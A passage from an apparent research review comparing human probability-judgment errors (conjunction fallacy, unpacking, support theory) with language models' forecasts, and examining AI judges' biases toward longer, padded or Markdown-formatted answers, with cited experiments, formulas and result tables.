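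Tversky and Kahneman explain the error by resemblance. Linda is much more like a feminist than like a bank teller, so adding that she is a feminist makes the statement fit her better. When other students ranked the statements by how well Linda fitted them, their average ranking almost matched the ranking by probability, with a correlation of 0.98. Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990), in *Typicality and reasoning fallacies*, predict more generally that the more typical a person is of a category, the more likely people will think it is that the person belongs to it. The same idea applies to the experiment with Sarah, where naming horses made the statement fit her less well.

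If resemblance is the cause, a detail that narrows an option should lower a judgment when it fits badly. In a question about the tennis player Björn Borg, added detail lowered one judgment and raised another. In October 1980, after Borg's fifth Wimbledon title in a row, 93 people ranked four possible outcomes of the next year's final, with 1 as the most probable. The average ranks for three of them were 1.7 for "Borg will win the match", 2.2 for "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" and 2.7 for "Borg will lose the first set". People correctly ranked a win as less probable when it included losing the first set. However, 72 percent of them wrongly ranked losing the first set and winning the match as more probable than losing the first set.

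Expertise in a subject does little to stop added detail from raising probability judgments. Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors about a woman with a blood clot in the lungs. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, but the doctors tended to rank it as more probable when it was paired with shortness of breath than when it was listed alone. Across five cases like this, they made the error in 91 percent of direct comparisons. Training in statistics helped more, but only when the two statements were easy to compare. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent rated "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" alone, compared with 82 percent of students without such training.

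### Forgotten cases, noise and hints

Three explanations compete with resemblance, and they make different predictions. The simplest is that detail helps people retrieve cases from memory. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. For seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, it was 4.7, although this group includes every word in the first. The more specific description also made words easier to recall, as other students given a minute to list such words produced 6.4 ending in "ing" and 2.9 with "n" in sixth place.

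Retrieval should make no difference when people already have every case in mind, so it explains the hung jury example well but the lottery ticket example badly. It also doesn't explain why "horses" lowered judgments when it appeared in the question but not when it appeared in the memorized list.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event $A$ by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which $A$ happened. With a small probability $d$, the person misreads an episode, so that a "yes" counts as a "no" or the reverse. The average estimate is then

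$$\overline{P_E}(A) = (1-2d)\,P(A) + d.$$

If $d$ is 0.1, an event with a true probability of 0.10 gets an average estimate of 0.18, and one with a true probability of 0.90 gets 0.82. Rare events have more "no" episodes that a person can misread as "yes", so their estimates go up. Estimates for three events of 0.10 each that can't happen together would add up to 0.54, while the estimate that any one of them happens would be only 0.34. In general, the estimates for $n$ such events add up to $(n-1)d$ more than the estimate for the whole. When there are only two possibilities and exactly one must happen, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 1, as they do in support theory.

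The model therefore accounts for much of the evidence behind support theory without any failure to think of cases. For the natural causes of death, a $d$ of 0.075 is enough to produce the 15-point gap between the three parts and the whole. Costello and Watts also tested a combination of judgments in which the errors should cancel,

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0,$$

and people's averages came strikingly close to zero, even though their individual estimates were biased.

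However, noise can't explain why listing the parts changes the judgment of the whole. In the noise model, the average estimate depends only on the true probability and on $d$, so a packed description and a list of its parts should receive the same average estimate. The drop from 56.2 to 44.6 percent for atypical examples contradicts this, as does the refinery result if the model extends to payments. Noise also can't push the total for two opposite statements below 100 percent, as happened in the alcohol and gasoline example.

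Noise can produce conjunction errors in individuals, because a person's estimate for "bank teller" may fall below their estimate for "feminist bank teller". But in Costello and Watts's model this can happen in at most half of all cases, well short of the 85 percent found in 1983. They reply that features of the original question inflated that figure, and that better-controlled experiments find between 10 and 50 percent. They also note that most conjunctions don't produce the error. Differences in averages are harder to reconcile with their model, since noise can't raise the average estimate for the longer statement above that for the shorter one. In the survey by Toubia and colleagues, the averages of the two groups, with about a thousand people in each, differed by almost a full point on the scale. Such a difference can vanish when people estimate how many women like Linda are bank tellers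 and how many are feminist bank tellers, so it depends on how the question is asked.

The third explanation is that people treat whatever a question mentions as a hint. Tversky and Koehler's telephone experiment controlled for one version of this. A digit of each participant's telephone number determined which question they got, so participants could not infer from it what the researchers considered likely, and their estimates still added up to more than 100 percent. But the participants did not read a list of examples, so the experiment can't rule out that people take a researcher's choice to mention tarantulas as a hint.

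In one of the later experiments on lists, 102 people read predictions about a woman called Maria. About half read that she "went on vacation to Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country", and the rest read a version that named Austria, Ireland and Portugal. Both groups said whether a trip to Denmark, Scotland or Spain would make the prediction true. People given similar examples sometimes took the category too narrowly, but the difference was significant for only 3 of 12 categories, all of them vague, such as presents for a mother. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that varied examples raised judgments about as much for the other nine. So examples can change how people understand a vague category, but the effect doesn't depend on that change.

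Similarly, people who see both statements about Linda may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. If so, choosing the longer statement need not be an error. But when separate groups each see only one statement, the group that sees the longer one still rates it as more likely. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 62 of the doctors in their study whether they had taken a symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

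### When to expect a rise or a fall

Support theory and the account based on typical members make conflicting predictions about unpacking in only one of three cases, when the example is atypical and has weaker support. The table applies both accounts to the probability that the hospital will send reminders. Under probability theory, unpacking should not change that probability.

| Example named in the description | Support theory | Typical members |
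|---|---|---|
| Typical: "by text message or some other means" | Rise or no change | No change |
| Atypical, with weaker support: "by telegram or some other means" | Rise or no change | Fall |
| Atypical, with stronger support: "through the app that all its patients already use, or some other means" | Rise or no change | Rise |

The experiments with atypical examples favor the second account, though it doesn't cover everything. People should assign a higher probability to a list of varied means than to a list of similar ones, and a long list of obvious means could lower the judged probability by making the plan seem more complicated. When a detail narrows the option, the judged probability should rise if the added condition fits what people know about the hospital and fall if it doesn't, although the correct probability can only fall or stay the same. The list "by post, telephone, text message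 or some other means" contains only typical examples, so it could easily leave people's judgments unchanged.

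## Do language models rate a possibility higher when more is said about it?

A language model might respond to "by post, telephone, text message or some other means" as people do, or quite differently. To find out, we first need to know how consistent its probability judgments are in general. If its answers already contradict each other, it could give the list and the packed description different probabilities for reasons unrelated to detail.

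### How consistent are the models' probabilities?

Early models were inconsistent in much the same way as people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about each event and each combination separately, and then checked sums that must equal zero if the answers obey the rules of probability. One of these was

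$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.$$

The probability that a day is rainy or cold equals the probability that it is rainy plus the probability that it is cold without rain. In the models' answers, as in people's, the two parts tended to add up to more than the whole.

This is subadditivity, but the descriptions need not be the cause. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a model in effect combines $N$ samples of an event with a prior expectation of one half, whose strength is $\beta$. The average estimate is then

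$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,P(A) + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

which is the noise formula of Costello and Watts with $\beta/(N+2\beta)$ in place of $d$. As in their model, the parts can add up to more than the whole merely because every estimate moves toward the middle.

The larger models in the study came closer to zero, though none was fully consistent. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend with ten classic questions about beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave the rational answer to two of them, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

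In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) repeated a 2020 experiment in which Americans judged whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states in that year's presidential election. In each of 553 runs, they gave GPT-5 the age, gender, education and home state of one participant, told it to answer as if the result were still unknown, and asked it for 78 probabilities.

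| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" statements rated above at least one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" statements rated below at least one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 100% for the two candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average distance from 100% for the four possible results in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |

GPT-5's remaining errors were nearly all of the milder type, in which it rated an "and" statement as more likely than one of its parts but not the other. In more than a third of their conjunction errors, people rated the statement above both parts. Runs of GPT-5 with larger "and" errors also had larger "or" errors, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign of a single mechanism. One simple possibility is that GPT-5 misjudges the "and" statement but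 then follows the rule that $P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$, so one mistake produces both errors. For example, if it gives two events 0.90 and 0.10 and their conjunction 0.12, the rule puts the "or" statement at 0.88, which is too low because one of the events alone has 0.90.

The near-perfect agreement between the two candidates' chances isn't evidence about unpacking, because support theory also predicts that two opposite judgments add up to 100 percent. The agreement across four results could have been better evidence, since support theory allows those four chances to add up to more than 100 percent. But the researchers let GPT-5 see its seven most recent answers, to imitate human memory. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 judged the second candidate in a state, it could always see its answer for the first and subtract that from 100.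 It could also see some of its earlier answers about pairs of states.

Models are much less consistent when they can't see their other answers. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast real events, one question at a time. The squared errors they report correspond to typical inconsistencies of about 22 percentage points for an event and its opposite, and about 47 points for sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen.

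Adding up more forecasts also adds more random error, which may explain part of this increase. On questions from prediction markets, the squared error was 0.077 for pairs and 0.120 for larger sets, about the difference we would expect from independent errors in three answers instead of two. On questions about data such as share prices, it rose from 0.016 to 0.328, far more than independent errors would explain. The squared error doesn't show whether the forecasts added up to too much, as support theory predicts, or too little. GPT-5.1 also ran a separate search for each question, so it may have based the forecasts on different articles.

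In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models, most of them fairly small, problems with three possible answers, exactly one of which was true. When the models judged each answer in a separate call, the three probabilities added up to 100.3 percent on average. The totals for individual problems may have been too high or too low, but there was no overall surplus like the one found in people.

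Asking a model related questions together can make its probability estimates more consistent and accurate. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), one of Google's Gemma models estimated the probabilities of dice outcomes. When the prompt included both an event and its opposite, and the model reasoned before answering, the two probabilities almost always added up to one and were more accurate than those it gave in separate calls.

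### Conjunction errors in recent models

The conjunction fallacy can be used to test how models respond to details that narrow a possibility, since an added condition can only lower the probability. Jhang wrote 20 new descriptions of people in the style of the Linda problem and gave them to several recent models. One was about Tomasz, who hikes nearly every weekend and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 percent probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club.

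For each person, the models also judged the unlikely statement alone, here that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck. People would tend to rate the longer statement higher. On average, no model showed a confirmed tendency to do so, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-effort setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated it lower. The models could still have made errors on individual descriptions that cancel out in the average, whereas the 18.8 percent for GPT-5 counts every violation, however small.

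Seeing the statements together made a small difference. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the longer statement 2.3 to 3.4 points higher relative to the shorter one when they judged the two in separate calls than when they judged both in one call. An AI judge that scores options one at a time is at a disadvantage because it can't compare a detailed option with a simpler version of it.

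The GPT-5.1 forecasts included a similar test using chains of events where each implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5 percent of the vote also wins by at least 1 percent. The narrower event's probability exceeded the broader one's by an average of just under 2 points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. Recent models therefore seem much less prone than people to rate a possibility as more probable because it has an added condition.

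### The missing test of unpacking

None of these experiments compares a packed description with a list of its parts. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a language model judges the same event both ways. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) comes close, since it uses the unpacking effect to interpret its results. In that study, 19 models gave the probabilities they thought words such as "likely" and "unlikely" express. The numbers for these two words added up to about 96 on average, compared with 85 for people. But none of the study's descriptions lists the parts of an event, and unpacking an event into its parts usually produces a total above 100.

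The missing experiment would have a model judge how probable it is that the hospital will send patients reminders, varying only the description. Each call must start a new conversation so that the model can't match its answer to an earlier one. The experiment must also compare one judgment of the packed description with one judgment of the whole list, because random error alone can inflate a sum of separate judgments.

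| Version | Wording added to "The hospital will send patients reminders" | What a difference from the packed version would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | None | |
| Typical list | "by post, telephone, text message or some other means" | A rise would support the unpacking principle |
| Atypical list | "by telegram, fax, courier or some other means" | A fall would suggest that weak examples displace stronger ones |
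| Extra words | "by whichever means it may eventually decide to use" | A rise would point to a preference for length |
| Words elsewhere | None, but "post, telephone, text message" appears in an unrelated word list in the prompt | A rise would suggest that bringing the cases to mind is enough |
| Narrowed | "by text message, two days ahead" | A rise would be a conjunction error |

If the typical list raises the judged probability and the extra words don't, length can't explain the increase. Another version would list the specialists who might take part in the rival plan, the joint clinics. Support theory predicts that this would lower the judged probability that the hospital chooses reminders.

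The model may also treat the choice of examples as a hint. To check this, a researcher could tell the model in half of the calls that a computer picked the examples at random from a complete list. If the effect disappears in those calls, the model was inferring something from the choice.

Another test compares calls where the model answers at once with calls where it reasons first. A model that reasons first may list post, telephone and text messages on its own. If providing the list raises the judgment only when the model answers at once, that is probably because the model overlooks some of the cases without it.

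Testing this requires new events, because models have probably read about the Linda problem and the estimates for natural causes of death, and may repeat what they have read. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. Models that solved the originals often failed on the easy versions, in some cases because they reused the memorized solution. They did better when the same easy problem had a new setting.

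The experiment also needs many events, because the effect of typical examples may be small. In the study that included Sarah and her pets, naming typical examples changed people's judgments by about 1 point, and naming atypical ones changed them by about 12. If the effect of a list varies between events with a standard deviation of 10 points, the experiment would need about 200 events to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points, and about 800 to detect an effect of 1 point. A small study could therefore miss a real effect of typical lists. Including some events with known frequencies would also show whether the list makes the model's judgments more or less accurate.

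Finally, the model should compare each of the same descriptions with the joint clinics, in both orders and with ties allowed, and judge which plan would shorten waits more. If the list changed only the probability judgments, the effect would matter for forecasting but would matter little for most AI judging.

### What happens when a model reads an argument

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about rationales. The study paired each of 100 everyday questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, with its correct answer and one wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of the 200 answers. Its argument for the bedroom was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and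 its argument against was that people in many households share them.

Seventeen models rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They rated each answer with no argument, with the argument for it, with the argument against it, and with both, giving 13,600 ratings in total. People gave 3,000 ratings with arguments, five for each answer in each condition. The human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. The table shows how much adding arguments changed the average rating. Each cell lists the change for social situations first, then for general common sense.

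| Argument shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Correct | −0.26 / −0.44 | +0.26 / +0.25 | +0.42 / +0.31 |
| For | Wrong | +0.47 / +0.45 | +0.88 / +1.03 | +0.82 / +0.92 |
| Against | Correct | −1.39 / −1.08 | −1.70 / −1.74 | −1.09 / −1.21 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.49 / −0.45 | −0.74 / −0.76 | −0.45 / −0.47 |
| Both | Correct | −0.75 / −0.65 | −0.60 / −0.54 | −0.32 / −0.36 |
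| Both | Wrong | +0.05 / −0.17 | +0.16 / +0.25 | +0.22 / +0.30 |

Favorable arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points and of correct answers by only about 0.25 to 0.4. Correct answers already had ratings of about 3.5 to 4.3, so they had less room to rise. Arguments against an answer lowered its rating, often by more than a full point, so more text about an answer didn't raise its rating in general. An argument's word count had almost no relation to how far the rating moved.

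However, people who read arguments for correct answers rated those answers lower than people who saw no arguments. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can undersell it. Somebody who reads a careful case that the bedroom is a "plausible" place to listen to the radio may conclude that it is only plausible. The two groups were made up of different people, but a general difference in strictness can't explain the result, because the group that read arguments rated wrong answers higher.

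Adding the opposing argument did not restore the original ratings. When the models saw both arguments, correct answers lost 0.3 to 0.6 points and wrong ones gained 0.2 to 0.3. For the OpenAI models on social questions, the gap between correct and wrong answers shrank from about 1.7 points without arguments to 1.1 with the argument for, 0.8 with the argument against and 1.0 with both. The gap also shrank for people and for the other models, on both sets of questions and with every combination of arguments. When the gap is smaller, another feature of an answer, such as its style, can more easily affect which one wins.

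The OpenAI models reacted more strongly than the others to arguments against an answer, perhaps because an OpenAI model wrote those arguments. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before. Cai and colleagues' experiment suggests that explanations still sway AI judges from 2026, though they don't sway every judge in the same direction.

### More news and worse forecasts

News articles can contain facts that a model didn't have, so they should improve its forecasts. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested this with small models and 500 questions whose outcomes were already known, such as whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. Only 15 percent of the events happened. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't.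 Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always said 15 percent would have scored 0.127.

| Model | Average forecast without news | Average forecast with news | Brier score without news | Brier score with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 49% | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Hermes-3 8B | 42% | 48% | 0.192 | 0.226 |

Both models became less accurate when they read real news about the question. The average forecast rose with the number of articles, from 20 percent with none to 46 percent with three to five. Questions that attract more coverage may differ in other ways, so the articles may not have caused all of this increase.

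The articles contained useful information that made the models slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. With news, the chance that Qwen gave a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that didn't rose from 71 to 72 percent, and for Hermes it rose from 72 to 75 percent. But the models also raised their forecasts overall, which hurt accuracy more than the better ranking helped it.

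For each question, Lu and Zhang also added five articles that a language model had written to give balanced coverage of the topic. These raised the average forecast by another 3 to 7 points and worsened the Brier score in all three setups. When Qwen instead made a separate forecast from each real article and took the median, its score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, so part of the harm came from giving it many articles at once. A prompt that stressed how rarely such events happen, together with a stricter selection of articles, lowered the score to 0.184, which was still worse than the 0.159 without any news.

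The rise resembles the enhancement effect in people, where evidence that fits every possibility makes all of them seem more probable. But the models only gave the probability that the event would happen. To show an enhancement effect, they would also have to give a higher probability that it won't happen when asked about that separately. Otherwise, they may simply lean toward "yes" when there is a lot to read. Qwen and Hermes have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may handle the articles better.

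### Is a rationale evidence, or does it only draw attention?

Palta and colleagues argue that, in principle, rationales like theirs add no evidence. Such rationales only describe circumstances that would matter if they were true. For example, a dropped glass might bounce if it lands on a trampoline, but mentioning a trampoline doesn't make it more likely that there is one.

A judge that had overlooked the possibility should still change its estimate, and we can work out by how much. Suppose the chance of a soft surface is 5 percent, and the glass bounces 90 percent of the time on a soft surface and 2 percent of the time on a hard one. The probability that it bounces is then

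$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.02 \approx 0.06.$$

A judge that considered only hard floors would have assigned a probability of 0.02, so the reminder justifies an increase of about 4 percentage points. If a judge goes from "technically possible" to "plausible" after reading about trampolines, it is probably treating a possible circumstance as a likely one.

The quality of an argument could also be evidence, if it is harder to argue well for something false. A judge that recognized this difference in quality should raise its ratings of correct answers more than its ratings of wrong ones after reading arguments for them. The models raised their ratings of wrong answers more. When they read only favorable arguments, this may be because correct answers had less room to rise on the scale. That does not explain the results when they read arguments for and against, because ratings of correct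 answers then fell and ratings of wrong ones rose. The existence of an argument was not informative either, since GPT-4o had written one for and one against every answer.

However, the models had no access to this information. In ordinary life, people argue more often for things that are true, so giving some weight to the existence of an argument isn't unreasonable. We could test how much of the effect comes from this inference by telling the model that somebody had written arguments for both sides and picked one at random. Another test could have the model write the best arguments for both sides before it sees the rationale. The rationale should then have little effect if it works only by raising points the model had overlooked.

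News articles are evidence in a way that rationales are not, but several articles may contain the same evidence. Suppose an event has a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report doubles the odds. The probability should rise to 33 percent. If two articles repeat the report and the model counts both, the odds double twice and the probability reaches 50 percent. *LEAP* (2026), a method for forecasting with language models, avoids this double counting by using only one article from each group that shares a source. This filtering doesn't help when a model raises its forecast after reading a balanced article, since one such article may be enough to draw the model's attention to the event.

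## Do AI judges prefer longer answers?

The forecasting models Qwen and Hermes gave higher probabilities when they had more articles to read. AI judges may likewise give an answer credit for its length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) recounts that Zheng and colleagues listed a preference for longer answers as one of three biases of AI judges in 2023. In the same year, Saito and colleagues found that AI judges preferred longer answers more than people did.

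The comparison with people matters because longer answers are often better. If a judge picks the longer answer 65 percent of the time, it may have a verbosity bias, or the longer answer may be better that often.

Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities with two designs. In a correlational study, they collect answers that naturally differ in length and check how often the longer one wins. These are the kind of answers judges see in practice, but longer answers usually say more, so the effect of length is mixed with the effect of content. In a controlled rewriting study, they lengthen an answer without adding content and check whether the verdict changes. This isolates the effect of length only if the rewriting changes nothing else.

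### Answers that differ in length anyway

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and twelve AI judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The two answers in a pair differed by 91 words on average. For each pair, a person said which answer was better, or that neither was, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The AI judges did the same, seeing each pair in both orders.

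People and AI judges both favored longer answers. People preferred the longer answer in 60.2 percent of comparisons and the judges in 64.9 percent, averaged over languages and criteria and adjusted for ties. Ten of the twelve judges favored it more often than people did. GPT-4o-mini favored it most, at 11.3 points above the rate for people, and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini favored it least, at 2.0 points below.

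However, the judges also declared far fewer ties, and this alone can produce such a gap. Suppose people call a share $t$ of the pairs ties, each tie counts as half a win for both answers, and the longer answer wins a share $p$ of the pairs they decide. Its overall share is then $(1-t)p + t/2$. A judge with exactly the same preference that never declares a tie would give it $p$, which is higher by

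$$p - \left[(1-t)\,p + \tfrac{t}{2}\right] = t\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

For overall quality, people called 13.8 percent of the pairs ties and gave the longer answer a share of 67.8 percent, so $p$ is about 0.71. We would therefore expect a gap of 2.9 points, and the actual gap was 3.2 points.

When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favored the longer one on overall quality 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Ties can't explain the whole gap. With 13.8 percent ties, they could account for at most 6.9 points under the formula. When the lengths differed by less than a quarter, the gap disappeared.

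When people called a tie but an AI judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. This share was similar for all five criteria, including safety, where people saw no difference in 94.6 percent of pairs. A longer answer may contain more warnings, but otherwise there is little reason to expect it to be safer. The share varied more between languages, from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish.

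An annotator who called two answers tied could have missed a real difference in quality, since one person labeled each pair, although a second person reviewed the work. People's preference for length also varies. The Hindi annotators favored the longer answer in 77.0 percent of comparisons and the judges did in 74.2 percent, so if we take people as the standard, the judges were slightly biased toward short answers in Hindi.

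Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a strong association between longer answers and better ranks in newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95 percent confidence interval 1.20 to 1.43). In simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, the difference was 1.66 places after two turns and 3.00 after six.

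The analysis compares answers to the same question evaluated by the same judge, and it adjusts for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. The result therefore can't be merely due to the best models writing the longest answers. But a model that writes twice as much as usual may well cover more, and completeness was one of the five criteria the judges had to score. Physicians had not finished their own review of the answers, so nobody knows whether they would have ranked the longer ones as highly.

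Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of length. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired long clinical answers with unrelated questions, and some judges still gave the answers high scores. Completeness can't explain those scores, because the answers didn't address the questions.

### Lengthening an answer without adding facts

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to hold the content fixed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote pairs of answers to 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, with more elaboration but no new facts. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. The correct verdict was always a tie, and Soumik gave each judge the score

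$$b = P(\text{judge picks the longer}) - P(\text{judge picks the shorter}).$$

A judge that always picked the longer answer would score $+1$, and one that called every pair a tie would score 0. Soumik tested five judges with three kinds of prompt between April and June 2025, and the table gives their scores.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, list of criteria and both orders |
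|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

In one passage, Soumik writes that all five judges preferred the shorter answer. This contradicts the table and seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that mixed up an answer's length with its position. The final scores use the actual length of each answer because the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. In those pairs, the longer answer was the original, without the added elaboration, so the scores are an imperfect measure of how judges respond to elaboration.

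With only 50 pairs, small scores may also be noise. The standard error of $b$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(\text{longer}) + P(\text{shorter}) - b^2}{50}},$$

which reaches 0.14 for a judge that never declares a tie and has no preference. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 under the minimal prompt are therefore compatible with no preference at all, and even the +0.24 of Gemini 2.5 Flash is less than two standard errors from zero if it declared no ties. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer answers. The difference of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is also too large to put down to chance, since its standard error is at most about 0.19 if the two judges' errors are independent.

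Soumik added a control in which the longer answer really was better. Each of 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, was paired with a copy cut off at the end of a sentence, at about 40 percent of the original length. Under the minimal prompt, all five judges preferred the complete answer, at rates from 88 percent for Llama to 100 percent for Claude and both Gemini models. This shows that Claude's and GPT-4o's low scores on the expanded answers don't come from a general dislike of length or an inability to tell the answers apart. The control is less informative about Llama and Gemini, because a judge that chose by length alone would also pass it.

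The prompt mattered almost as much as the judge. Compared with the minimal prompt, the two more elaborate prompts raised the score in eight of ten cases, and GPT-4o went from no preference to a moderate preference for longer answers. This may be partly because the most elaborate prompt asked the judge to score completeness and depth of reasoning, and extra detail can look like both. That prompt also brought most judges closer to human preferences on another set of 400 pairs. Claude's agreement with people rose from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 63.5 to 71.0 percent. Choosing a prompt for its agreement with people could therefore produce a judge that favors long answers more.

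### The effect of formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge in Soumik's study except Llama. To test formatting, Soumik used another 50 pairs of answers, each with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. Soumik showed each pair in both orders and used the same scoring as for length, with the formatted answer in place of the longer one.

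| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Share of 30 pairs in which it chose Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| People | | 57% |

The human figure comes from two annotators, one of them Soumik, and they agreed on only 53 percent of the 30 pairs. It still suggests that readers had no strong preference, and Gemini's 97 percent is far above any plausible human rate.

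The preference for formatted answers depended on the subject. In mathematics, where headings and lists may make the steps easier to follow, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the formatted answer every time. In creative writing, Claude had no preference, Gemini weakly preferred formatted answers (+0.25), and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45).

Formatting makes the correlational studies harder to interpret. If longer answers also tend to have more headings and lists, a judge that favors lists will appear to favor length. Neither Mikhailov and colleagues nor Ansari and colleagues report an analysis that separates the effect of length from that of formatting.

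### Padding the better answer

Unlike Soumik, whose pairs were not supposed to contain a better answer, Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was better. They took 500 mathematics and science questions from the collection that Ye and colleagues had built for their tests. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. Lukassen and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo to pad either the better or the worse answer with phrases that were on topic but redundant.

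Ye and colleagues padded only the worse answer. A judge that rewards padding makes more mistakes in this test, but one that dislikes padding would have looked unbiased, because it makes more mistakes when the better answer is padded.

| Judge | Correct verdicts without padding | With the worse answer padded | With the better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
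| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, rewarded padding. All five judges from 2026 penalized it, choosing the better answer less often once it was padded, and GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell by 19 points. Xu and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o-mini marked down obvious filler.

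The prompt told the judges not to let length influence them, but not every lost point is necessarily an error. The better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so in some pairs the padded version may have become the worse one. No people judged the padded pairs to check this. The drop therefore shows that newer judges dislike redundant wording, but not that they penalize it more than they should.

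Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, a new kind of judge that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, which makes it much cheaper. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. Across the eight models tested, median accuracy fell from 99 to 94 percent when the researchers padded the better answer and didn't change when they padded the worse one.

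The effect of padding varied between models in direction as well as strength, even when the models came from the same company. Cloudflare's Clef chose the better answer 99 percent of the time, but only 93 percent when that answer was padded. Clef Flash, also from Cloudflare, favored padded answers. It chose the better answer 92 percent of the time without padding, 97 percent when that answer was padded, and 86 percent when the worse answer was padded.

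### Longer options in questions about images

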